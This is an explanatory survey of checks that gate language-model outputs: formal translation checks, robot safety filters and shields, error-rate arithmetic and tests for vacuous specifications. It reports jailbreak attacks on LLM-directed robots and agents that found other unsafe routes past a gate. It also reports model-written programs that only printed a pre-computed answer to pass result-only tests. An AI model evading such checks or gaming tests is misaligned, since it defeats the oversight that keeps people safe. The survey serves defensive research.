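*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to look for translation errors without a reference answer. A model turns a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula, with no memory between steps. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model inspects all four texts, picks the first step that went wrong, and redoes the work from there.

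They tested this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. At first the formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code. After up to three repairs, they agreed for 79% to 86%. GPT-5.2 almost always identified the first step as the source of the disagreement. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it for the diagnosis only, agreement on GPT-5.2's translations rose to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

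However, the two formulas can match even when the translation is wrong. Suppose the shop's manual allows refunds of up to 50 dollars within 30 days of purchase, and the model writes only r ≤ 50. The English version of that formula is "A refund may not exceed 50 dollars", which becomes r ≤ 50 again. The formulas match, although both omit the 30-day deadline. If the first step drops a condition and the other two steps are perfect, the formulas will always match, because the comparison doesn't include the original sentence. The check works only indirectly, to the extent that rules that are hard to translate also tend to come out differently the second time.

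Modest evidence supports that link. A separate language model compared each original rule with its English reconstruction and flagged a contradiction or an unrelated meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas disagreed as when they agreed. Repair raised the number of rules with matching formulas from 258 to 378 out of 453, counting each model's run separately, while the share of matching rules with a flag stayed at about 15%. So repair doesn't seem to produce agreement by making the translations worse, but it doesn't make matching rules less likely to be flagged either.

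One of the researchers also read 25 of the formulas without knowing the solver's verdict. A detail was wrong in 1 of the 14 that had passed and in 3 of the 11 that had failed. The other 8 that had failed were faithful translations, so a gate would have rejected them wrongly. With so few formulas, the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

### Testing a formula on examples

Concrete examples make a forgotten deadline easier to catch. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, by Raza and Milic-Frayling, describes a method called Semantic Self-Verification, in which the model writes one example that each rule should allow and one that it should forbid. For the refund sentence, these might be 40 dollars on day 10 and 40 dollars on day 45. The solver combines each example with the formula. The first combination should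 be satisfiable and the second unsatisfiable. The formula r ≤ 50 allows 40 dollars on any day, so the second test fails and reveals the missing condition. This works only if the model writes an example that involves the date.

On 230 questions from the analytical section of American law school admission tests, GPT-4 with this check verified 21.7% of its answers, or about 50. According to the dataset's labels, 94.0% of those were right. The researchers checked the rest against the original test answers and found that the labels were wrong, so the corrected figure is 100%. On four other sets of logic problems, the method verified between 25% and 75% of the answers, and after corrections all of the verified answers were right.

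With the weaker GPT-3.5, coverage fell to between 0 and 16%, and five wrong answers passed. In one, the model had merged "nice" and "kind" into a single property, and neither example distinguished the two. In another, the formula and the example contained the same stray "not". All of these problems are puzzles that state every relevant fact and have one right answer. Precision would probably be lower on texts like the confidentiality agreements, where the model would have to guess which examples the parties meant to forbid.

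FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's system, checks a language model's translation of a sentence into logic without using a language model. A hand-built grammar of English derives the sentence's possible logical readings, and an SMT solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The system abstains if the grammar can't handle the sentence or the search runs out of time. When it was used as a gate for reasoning problems, every answer it let through was correct. Feedback from the check also raised the rate at which the model repaired failed formulas, from 4.8% to 22.8% when the feedback included the reason for the failure, and to 62.6% when it included the nearest legitimate reading.

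This check is the most independent, since a grammar and a language model are unlikely to make the same mistake. But its logic has no functions or equality, so it can't express a limit such as paid − refunded. It also accepts every legitimate reading of an ambiguous sentence, including one the policy's writer didn't intend.

### Checking the reasoning and training the translator

Chatbots often explain how they reached an answer, and a gate can check the explanation too. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and checks whether it follows from the earlier steps. If a step doesn't follow, a model proposes premises that would make it follow, drawn from the question, the source document or common sense. The reasoning passes if every step has support and there are no contradictions.

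In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie, a child born in 2005, applies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" follows once the system adds the commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The step "Charlie is at most 15" is consistent with this premise but not proved by it, because someone who is at most 18 may be 14. Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that this step would contradict the premise. The system should instead report it as lacking support.

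On three datasets, the share of answers whose reasoning passed, and the accuracy of those answers, were:

| Dataset | Reasoning passed | Correct among passed | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

Passing the check makes a correct answer much more likely on the puzzles, but only three percentage points more likely in biomedicine. When the model revised its reasoning in response to the errors found, the pass rates rose to about 60%, 25% and 33%, while precision fell slightly on the first two datasets. The system's weakness is that it supplies its own premises. If a step needs a false premise, a model may provide it, and the solver will then confirm that the step follows. Feng and colleagues have a second model review the premises,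 but acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

The other approach is to improve the translator. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled a teacher model's attempts to solve problems with Z3. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer through a working, nontrivial formula that used the facts in the problem, and trained smaller models on these attempts. Across 37 benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The share of its solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%. A 27-billion-parameter model was already at 99.1% accuracy per attempt and reached 99.5%.

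When a gate compares several translations of a correct answer, any stray variation among them makes it label the answer "ambiguous". A consistent translator like this one might therefore let ARc accept more answers without lowering its threshold, although nobody has tested that. The scores count right answers, but a model can reach a right answer with a formula that misstates the problem. Ganguly and colleagues accept that no automatic check can certify that a formula preserves the meaning of a text.

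A builder can sometimes avoid translating prose. The shop's assistant could output a small record with an order number, a type of claim and an amount, and the gate could check the record against the shop's data, just as it checks a tool call. Ordinary code would then write the sentence to the customer from a template: "You can get up to 80 dollars back on order 7." The customer would get an answer the gate has checked in full, but the assistant could answer only the kinds of question the shop had foreseen.

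## Checking commands to machines and robots

When a gate blocks a refund, the shop's database stays as it was. Suppose the shop also has a warehouse robot that takes driving commands from an AI model. If the gate blocks a command while the robot is rolling at 2 m/s, the robot keeps rolling. To fail closed, the gate therefore has to send a *fallback* command, such as full braking, that works from wherever the robot is at that moment.

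The facts are also less certain, because the gate can look up exactly what a customer paid but gets a robot's speed and position from sensors, which are always slightly wrong. The check has a deadline too, since the readings go out of date as the robot moves. *CT-SAFR* (2026), a framework for robots that work near people, reports that its collision check finishes within 45 milliseconds 95% of the time. A robot at 2 m/s covers 9 cm in 45 milliseconds. In the other 5% of cases the robot travels farther before the check finishes, so the gate needs a timer that applies the brakes if the check hasn't finished in time.

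### The distance a robot needs to stop

Suppose the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², which means it loses 1.5 m/s of speed every second. Suppose also that up to 0.2 seconds can pass before a new command replaces the current one, including the time for sensing and checking. At 2 m/s the robot covers 0.4 m during that delay. Braking from speed v at rate b then takes v²/(2b), which is 4/3 or 1.33 m. The robot needs 1.73 m in all, so it may keep its present speed only if

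d > 0.2·v + v²/3

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. With an obstacle at 1.8 m, the command passes. The rule multiplies v by itself, so proofs about it need nonlinear arithmetic, but the gate only has to evaluate it.

Now suppose the speed sensor can be off by 0.1 m/s. The true speed may be 2.1 m/s, in which case the robot needs 0.42 + 1.47 = 1.89 m and hits the obstacle at 1.8 m. As with the missing refund records, the gate has to establish that the rule holds for every possible value, here every speed within the sensor's error. The required distance grows with speed, so testing the worst case is enough. If e is the largest error in the speed and f the largest error in the distance, the rule becomes

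d − f > 0.2·(v + e) + (v + e)²/3

If the distance reading can be off by up to 5 cm, the robot may hold its speed only when the reading is above 1.94 m. When a rule's worst case isn't obvious, a solver can search the ranges for a combination of values that breaks the rule.

The gate's trusted parts include the assumed error bounds and braking rate. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.2 m/s², the robot needs 2.07 m to stop, even with perfect sensors. Error bounds also don't help if the sensor fails to detect a glass door.

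### Staying where braking still works

*CT-SAFR* requires a distance of more than 0.8 m from a stationary worker and 1.5 m from an active one. The example robot satisfies this rule when it is 1 m from a stationary worker and approaching at 2 m/s, but it would hit the worker even if it braked fully at once. A fixed margin of 0.8 m is safe for this robot only if its speed is limited to about 1.2 m/s.

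The gate therefore has to keep the robot in a set of states that it can always remain in. Here that set is d > v²/3, the states in which immediate braking is enough. The proof takes one step, like the proof about the running total of refunds:

- If the robot brakes, the distance left and the distance needed shrink by the same amount, so it stays in the set.
- If the robot holds its speed until the next command, it uses up 0.2·v of the distance, and the gate checked beforehand that this much was to spare.

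Every permitted command keeps the robot in the set, and braking is always available, so the proof covers drives of any length. In the example, the robot holds its speed and moves from 1.8 m to 1.4 m from the obstacle. Holding that speed again before braking would take 1.73 m, so the gate applies the brakes, and the robot stops 7 cm from the obstacle.

A robot that speeds up needs more room. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot may accelerate at rate A for up to ε seconds if its distance from every stationary obstacle is more than

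v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v)

With A = 0, this is the rule above. With A = 1 m/s², the example robot needs 2.03 m, so at 1.8 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate. The proof, done in a theorem prover, leaves all the quantities as symbols, so it covers any robot that fits the model, however strong its brakes are.

The guarantee has to be weaker when obstacles move, because someone can always walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues call a robot *passively safe* if it has always stopped before any collision happens. Guaranteeing this requires a known maximum speed for the obstacles. If a person walks toward the example robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 2.3 m in the 1.53 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the gate has to start stopping the robot when they are about 4 m apart. A passively safe robot can still stop in front of a forklift that is too close to brake in time. The stronger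 property, *passive friendly safety*, leaves others enough space to stop, but proving it also requires assumptions about their brakes and reaction times.

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a slow robot on wheels, but a drone can't switch off its motors in the air. *PEACE* (2026), a system in which a language model plans drone flights, uses a different fallback for each of its two rules. If a command asks for an altitude outside the permitted band, the gate changes it to the nearest permitted altitude. If a command would take the drone outside a boundary around its takeoff point, the gate aborts the command and tells the planner why. Both checks are plain geometry, so people can verify them without considering the language model.

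### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Braking hard at the last moment is safe in the example but unpleasant, and many designs intervene earlier and more gently. They use a *control barrier function*, a formula B that is zero or more exactly when the state is safe. For the example robot, B = d − v²/3. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) gives the usual condition for systems that act in steps:

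B at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) · B now

The number γ controls how quickly the robot may use up its margin. At 1.8 m, B is 0.47, and holding the speed for one step lowers it to 0.07. With γ = 1, the command passes because B only has to stay at or above zero. With γ = 0.5, B must stay at or above 0.23, so the command fails. The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to what the model proposed, which here is to brake at about 0.6 m/s².

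*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that if an obstacle blocks the model's intended path, correcting each command to the closest safe one can hold the robot safely at the obstacle's edge without ever leading it around. Its method keeps the safety condition strict and adds a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle. Software agents have a related problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a gate blocked 94% of tool-using agents' unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

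### Simplex, shields and ModelPlex

Engineers were building safeguards around controllers they didn't trust long before language models existed. In the *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine most of the time, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. In the warehouse, the AI model is the complex controller, full braking is the simple one, and the stopping-distance rule determines when to switch.

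For the warehouse robot, a person can work out the safe region by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute it automatically for controllers that learn by trial and error. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent picks any response the environment could make. A state is in the safe region if the controller can follow the rules forever from there, whatever the opponent does. A *shield* then permits exactly the actions that guarantee the system stays in that region.

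Their example is a water tank that must stay below 100 liters and never run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The shield blocks commands to open the valve above 93 liters, because at 94 liters three seconds of inflow could bring the tank to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters, since closing it at 3 could empty the tank. Checking only the current level would catch both problems too late.

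A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can come after the controller and replace unsafe choices. The second arrangement works with a controller that nobody can retrain, such as a commercial language model. Either way, the guarantee holds only while the environment matches its model. If the inlet delivers 3 liters per second, more than the model allows, the tank can overflow even though the shield is working as designed.

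*ModelPlex* also checks the model itself while the machine runs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that ModelPlex starts with a proof that every state the model can reach from a safe start is safe. At run time, a monitor takes two successive measurements and tests whether the model could have gone from the first to the second. If so, the proof applies to the new state. The monitor formula comes from the proved model by a method that is itself proved correct. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from a Simplex monitor in this proved method and in its check on the model.

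On the wet floor, for example, 0.2 seconds of braking should slow the robot from 2 to 1.7 m/s. If the second reading is still 2 m/s, an error of 0.1 m/s in each reading can't explain the difference, so the brakes must be weaker than the proof assumed. A Simplex monitor with the original formula would still use the assumed braking strength. ModelPlex can detect a physical fault only through its effects, so its alarm may still come too late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the monitor detects such a fault at the earliest possible time, but that recovery would require the fallback to act when the fault begins. By the time the alarm sounds, the robot has less distance left in which to stop, and its fallback uses the same weak brakes.

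### Proofs about a neural controller

These designs all treat the controller as a black box, but other research proves properties of a neural controller directly. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends an SMT solver to *ReLUs*, common neural network components that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. (The name refers to the simplex algorithm for linear inequalities, not to the Simplex architecture.) The user specifies a range of sensor readings and a forbidden command, and Reluplex either finds a reading in the range that makes the network issue the command or proves that there is none.

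Every ReLU can be on or off, so the number of cases can double with each one. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Later tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN handle much larger networks, but none close to the size of a large language model. The proof also covers only the network's outputs, so showing that the robot won't hit anything requires combining the proof with a model of the brakes and the floor. Each retrained network also needs a new proof.

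### Gates for robots that a language model directs

A language model usually directs a robot by choosing steps such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the mail", and conventional software turns each step into motion. The review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a safety filter needs the action, the state and the rules in a form it can evaluate. Distances and speeds are already in such a form, but a person or program has to translate rules about rooms, objects and people into one.

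In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) used *linear temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. GPT-4 translated English rules into formulas. A monitor blocked any step that would break a formula, gave the model an explanation and had it try again. The monitor could also enforce some duties. For example, if a rule required the robot to put the mail on the office table after shelving a book, the monitor blocked the model from ending the task until the robot had done so.

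With the rules only in its prompt, GPT-4 followed them in 56% of runs in simulated homes. With the monitor, compliance was 84% for tasks about moving between rooms and 94% for tasks that also involved handling objects. After experts verified the formulas, it was 100% for both. Verification also raised task completion from 76% and 88% to 98%, because mistranslated rules had been blocking legitimate work. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules per task, compliance was again 100% using the monitor with verified formulas, compared with 34% using rules in the prompt. As with *SOTERIA*, a perfect score is expected because of the monitor's design. The real-robot experiment also assumed no mechanical failures.

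*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts from three general rules fixed in advance: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A second language model uses the robot's current map to turn these into specific temporal-logic rules. This model doesn't receive the user's messages, so an attacker can't use them to make it drop a rule. An algorithm then compares the robot's plan with the specific rules and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

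The researchers attacked the robot's planner with requests such as blocking an emergency exit or running into a person. They used a program that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training. RoboGuard reduced the share of attacks that produced an unsafe plan from 92.3% to 2.3%. Attackers who could see all of RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks.

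Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the generated rules, so the remaining failures come from rules that the second model missed or got wrong. In some tests, for instance, it had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When it wrote its rules without first reasoning step by step, attack success in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The gate also depends on an accurate map. When the real robot was told to find a person and run into them, it was free to explore until its mapping software detected someone, and RoboGuard added a rule to protect that person only after the detection. If the software detects the person from 1.5 m away while the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the rule comes too late. Temporal logic doesn't represent stopping distances, so a gate like this also needs one of the lower-level checks.

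*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which checks a user's command before any plan exists. A language model lists possible hazards and missing facts, and SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template. It then applies fixed rules to accept, reject or defer the command. For example, it may defer a command to fetch a bottle so that it can ask what the bottle contains. If it accepts the command, it uses the templates to produce a contract, which sets out the conditions that must always hold, those that apply to particular actions, and those that stop the robot. The solver Z3 checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor checks it again during execution.

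The main test used 230 commands:

| Gate | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Unclear commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP (rules in temporal logic) | 85.5% | 26% | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Can't defer |

SafeGate has the best balance on clear commands, but it asked for clarification much less often than either language model on unclear ones, where asking is the right answer. RoboGuard's earlier 2.3% came from attacks on behavior its three rules were meant to prevent, while this benchmark includes commands that are dangerous because of a missing fact or a later consequence, so its 39% here doesn't contradict the earlier result. Obi and colleagues wrote both the benchmark and the first hazard templates, which probably favors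 SafeGate.

These numbers cover only the stages before planning, so none of them measures the Z3 check. The results for the contracts on a real robot are qualitative. The monitor's fallback is to halt the robot and refuse all further actions, which is simple and hard to override. But a robot that halts in a doorway during a fire blocks an emergency exit, one of the harms in the RoboGuard tests.

A rejection can also give the model useful information. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports real flights in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the commands. In one, the software unexpectedly rejected a command because it would cross the flight boundary, and the model recovered in a single turn. These were single demonstrations, so they don't establish a success rate.

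### Should the model write the plan or the constraints?

A builder could also have the model describe the problem formally and leave the planning to a solver. The resulting plan is then correct for the problem as described. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, compared the two approaches on 100 puzzles about stacking blocks, with and without one extra sentence such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." For the formal descriptions they used SMT code and PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The table gives the share of correct plans for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash:

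| What the model writes | Without the extra rule | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| The plan itself | 98% | 59% |
| PDDL, all at once | 97% | 60% |
| PDDL first, then an edit for the rule, with errors corrected | 97% | 76% |
| SMT code for Z3, with errors corrected | 53% | 31% |

Using a solver for the planning brought almost no benefit in itself. The gain came from adding the rule as a separate edit, though this didn't help every model. In a second set of puzzles, about finding a coin in a house, Gemini scored 57% with the extra rule whether it wrote the plan or edited PDDL. SMT code did worst on the blocks, probably because PDDL has built-in constructs for actions and their effects, which the model has to define from scratch for Z3. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

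The scores count a plan as wrong whether it breaks the rule or only fails to reach the goal, so they don't show how many plans would have been dangerous. A gate can also combine the two approaches by having the model write the plan, which changes with every task, and people write or verify the safety rules, which rarely change. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, experts verified the formulas.

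## Measuring the gate and testing its trusted parts

In the test of robot commands, RoboGuard accepted 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones. A warehouse owner can't work out from those two rates alone what share of the accepted commands will be unsafe, because that also depends on how often unsafe commands arrive. The same is true of any gate behind a language model, since the mix of outputs reaching the gate can change even when the gate stays the same.

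### What share of the accepted outputs is wrong

Call an output wrong if the gate's owner wouldn't want it to go through, whether or not it breaks the written rule. Three rates then describe the model and its gate:

- p is the *base rate*, the share of the model's outputs that are wrong.
- a is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the gate lets through.
- b is the *false rejection rate*, the share of correct outputs that the gate blocks.

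The gate is deterministic, so the rate a depends on the mix of wrong outputs it receives. The refund gate always blocks a refund of 90 dollars on order 7 and always accepts one of 80, even if the customer was owed 30. If one wrong proposal in a hundred is of the kind the gate accepts, a is 1%.

The *acceptance rate* is p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b), which adds the wrong outputs that slip through to the correct ones that pass. By Bayes' rule, the error rate among accepted outputs is

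p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b))

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs from each of two models, behind a gate with a = 1% and b = 10%:

| | Model wrong 5% of the time | Model wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 5,000 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 50 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 8,550 | 4,500 |
| Acceptance rate | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| Error rate among accepted outputs | 0.06% | 1.1% |

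The gate is the same in both columns, but errors are about 19 times as common among the outputs it accepts from the weaker model. The gate divides the odds of an error by (1 − b)/a, which is 90 here. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:1,710 for the stronger model and from 1:1 to 1:90 for the weaker one. An owner who switches models can end up with many more accepted errors without changing the gate. An attack can be worse, because it may raise a as well as p.

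For the same reason, results from a test set with many errors don't carry over directly to settings where errors are rarer. In ARc's test, a third of the answers were unacceptable, and the error rate among accepted answers was 5.6%. With the same a and b, that rate would fall to about 0.6% if only 5% of all answers were unacceptable.

To estimate a, someone has to collect outputs known to be wrong and run them through the gate. Even if the gate blocks all 300 in a set of independent wrong outputs, the owner can be 95% confident only that a is below about 1%.

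A gate can also reach a = 0 by blocking everything. Dantas and colleagues therefore use the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a rule. A gate that blocks everything scores zero on this measure. They assign the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of their survey's nine main claims, so an owner should probably measure these rates locally instead of taking them from a paper.

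### Retries and long runs

Most gates let the model try again after a rejection. Suppose every attempt at some request is wrong, and the gate accepts a wrong output with probability a = 1%. The gate blocks ten independent attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so a wrong output gets through with probability 9.6%. If the model repeats the same wrong output, the gate gives the same result each time and the chance stays at 1%.

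Retries do less harm when the model is sometimes right. With the weaker model in the table, the gate accepts a wrong output for 0.5% of requests when one attempt is allowed and 1.1% when ten are allowed. But the error rate among accepted outputs is 1.1% in both cases, because retries add correct and wrong outputs in the same proportion as the first attempt.

Requests that need many retries tend to be the ones the model can't handle. Suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 requests right on the first attempt and never gets the other 100 right, and the gate accepts every correct output and 1% of wrong ones. With one attempt per request, about 1 of the 901 accepted outputs is wrong. With up to ten attempts, nearly 10 of 910 are. If the log records the number of each attempt, the owner can compare outputs accepted on the first attempt with those accepted later and set the retry limit accordingly.

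Feedback from the gate can raise or lower the error rate. It lowers p if it points the model to a real mistake, such as a wrong order number, but raises a if it mostly reveals what the gate measures. For example, if a rejection message states the 80-dollar limit, the next proposal will probably be 80 dollars, and the false acceptance rate for wrong proposals of that amount is close to 100%. A message such as "check what this customer is owed" would be safer.

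Two methods of reaching an answer can share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove the answer is correct. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, studied reasoning models that translate scheduling and logic problems into programs. The models usually worked out an answer in their reasoning before they wrote the program. Of the 84 programs that computed the result afresh after the model had reached a wrong answer, 37 printed the same wrong answer.

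Small error rates also add up over a long job. At the 0.1% error rate per step that ITWeb quoted from AWS's chief executive, a 1,000-step run has a 37% chance of having no errors (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a gate catches 99% of those errors and the model corrects every caught error, the chance of a run with no uncaught errors rises to 99%. But if the gate also blocks 0.1% of the correct steps, and each of these blocks stops the run until a person intervenes, only about 37% of runs finish uninterrupted. On long jobs, the false rejection rate has to be about as low as the owner's target error rate.

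These figures assume that errors are independent. If one misunderstanding at the start causes errors in many later steps, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs have none.

### Types that carry probabilities

A programming language can put such rates into its types. *A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (Toro, Olmedo and Ye, 2026) does this with *distribution types*, which list the possible types of a result and the probability of each. In the paper's example, a company requires its login service to work 95% of the time, but the service relies on an outside system that works only 90% of the time. The outside system's type is "true or false with probability 90%, an error with probability 10%". This conflicts with the login service's type, and the language reports the conflict at the requirement that fails.

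A programmer can also leave a probability unknown, and the language treats it as a variable with constraints. Suppose the company sends a share w of its requests to a server that works 90% of the time and the rest to one that works 98% of the time. The combined success rate is 98 − 8w percent, which is at least 95% when w is at most 0.375. The language can confirm that such a w exists.

A model call could have a type of this kind, such as "a correct refund with probability 95%, a wrong one with probability 5%". The type system would then work out what this implies for a larger program containing the call. But someone has to supply the 95%, and a new model or a new kind of customer would outdate that figure.

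*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small formal language for agents that includes probabilistic choice, but leaves distribution types for later work. It gives a model call the type "text in, text out" and covers only the case where the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Liu argues that this deterministic case covers most real use because 72% of the agent configurations that state a temperature set it to 0.3 or less. The argument is weak because that range includes temperatures above zero, which the deterministic case doesn't cover.

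The paper's theorems, which Liu checked in Coq, still help someone building a gate. They show that a well-typed agent either returns a value of its declared type or stops with an error at a failed check, provided its model and tool calls return. They also show that a loop limited to n steps stops within n steps, which caps retries. Zhou and colleagues give a model call the type "a value of type t, or nothing", which likewise doesn't specify how often the result is nothing. For now, builders have to measure error rates from logs and labeled samples.

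### Premises that prove anything

The rates describe the gate as a whole. To find out why a wrong output got through, or to stop one from getting through, the owner has to test the trusted parts one by one.

Contradictory premises are hard to notice because they make every proof succeed. Bierman and colleagues catch them with an extra query on the context. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that also works in a proof assistant, where there may be no solver to query. The checker replaces the statement to be proved with an arbitrary new one and runs the same proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the statement, and the most likely cause is a contradiction among the premises.

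This test came from a case involving a formula from a mathematical reference work. The formal version looked faithful when translated back into English, but two of its assumptions, about the completeness and the order of a list of zeros, contradicted each other. The equivalent test for the refund program is to try to prove that every refund is exactly 12,345 dollars, and that proof must fail.

A check passes *vacuously* when it passes without testing anything. For example, the rule "every request gets a reply" holds in a system that never receives a request. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the automatic detection of vacuity to a 2001 paper on model checking. Commercial model checkers now look for it routinely, but the hand-written checks around AI agents usually have no such safeguard.

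Tests can be vacuous too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write programs that check solvers' proofs, and no agent's report counts as evidence. To test the system's safeguards, Philipp planted seven vacuous tests, including a skipped test and one that compared a file with itself. The safeguards missed all seven until the system gained a check for vacuous tests.

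### Rules that are true but too weak

A weak rule, like the queue condition in the Liquid Haskell study, gives no warning until someone notices a bad output. In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), two numbers must have no common factor greater than 1. A model's condition required only that they not both be even, so a verifier could approve a program that returns 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

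Weak rules seem common in model-written specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failed Dafny programs from a small model and attributed 52.2% of them to weak specifications and only 3.5% to trivial ones that looked like cheating. *ExVerus* (2026) found that a set of verification tasks contained many conditions that are always true, and kept only the 67 tasks that passed five rounds of screening by a language model.

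*Verified but Vacuous* proposes a quick test: at least one postcondition must refer to the separately written specification. In an internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had verified failed the test. In a reproduction of another team's method, about 98% failed, but that method was never meant to link postconditions to a separate specification, so the figure may reflect the method's format more than its quality. Because the test checks only names, a component with a sensible contract can fail, and one that refers to an always-true condition passes.

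*ProofPulse* (Silva, 2026) instead uses the record of which parts of a program and its contract the proof relied on. A precondition that no proof needs may be unnecessary, and the contract may not cover code that no proof uses. On 252 programs, the tool was precise at finding unnecessary preconditions and vacuous proofs, though Silva notes that it can't fully capture what an author meant.

The most direct test is *mutation*, which means breaking the program on purpose to see whether the checker rejects it. The contract for PayQueue fails this test because it allows a body that pays nobody. Philipp made 500 small changes to verified code. Of the 492 versions that compiled, the verifier rejected 396, or 80.5%. Someone has to read the versions that passed, because many were harmless but some weren't. All six handmade changes to the code that prints the verdict in Philipp's system passed verification,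 and one of them printed "verified" for every proof the checker had rejected. A gate has the same weakness in any code that turns a verdict into an action.

Mutation can't expose everything a rule leaves out. A checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere would satisfy Philipp's specification, which only requires that the checker never accept a bad proof. To find such omissions, a person has to read the rule and ask what else the program could do.

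When the model's output is a program, the owner should also run it on data the model hasn't seen. Amonkar and colleagues found 47 programs that just printed the answer from the model's reasoning. The usual test checks only the result, so all 26 programs whose answer was right passed. When the researchers hid the problem's values behind placeholders until the program ran, the models did 97% less solving in their reasoning and were no less accurate.

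### Readers that disagree and facts that go stale

The proof checker drat-trim reads −010 as −8 because it takes the leading zero as a sign of base eight, while Philipp's checkers read it as −10. Drat-trim's reading led it to accept a proof that a formula was contradictory when the formula had a solution. If a shop's gate read "010" as 8 and its refund tool read it as 10, the tool would pay an amount the gate had not checked. Rebuilding each tool call from checked fields prevents this, but the same fault can arise wherever two programs read the same text, such as a translator and a solver.

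Philipp's own system had such a fault. Independent reviewers rejected one of its specifications in four of six reviews, although the agents' own tests passed every time. In the fourth review, they found that two readers divided a specially written symbol differently, which made the system report a false claim as both validated and certified. The remedy was a *differential test*, which gives both readers the same text and compares the results piece by piece. It covered every file in the collection plus two million random or altered inputs and found no further disagreement.

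One of the system's parsers has no second version to compare it with, so reviewers planted 18 errors in it. The original tests missed 15, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to catch them all. For a refund limit of 80 dollars, the easiest way to catch the swapped comparison is to test refunds of 80 and 81 dollars.

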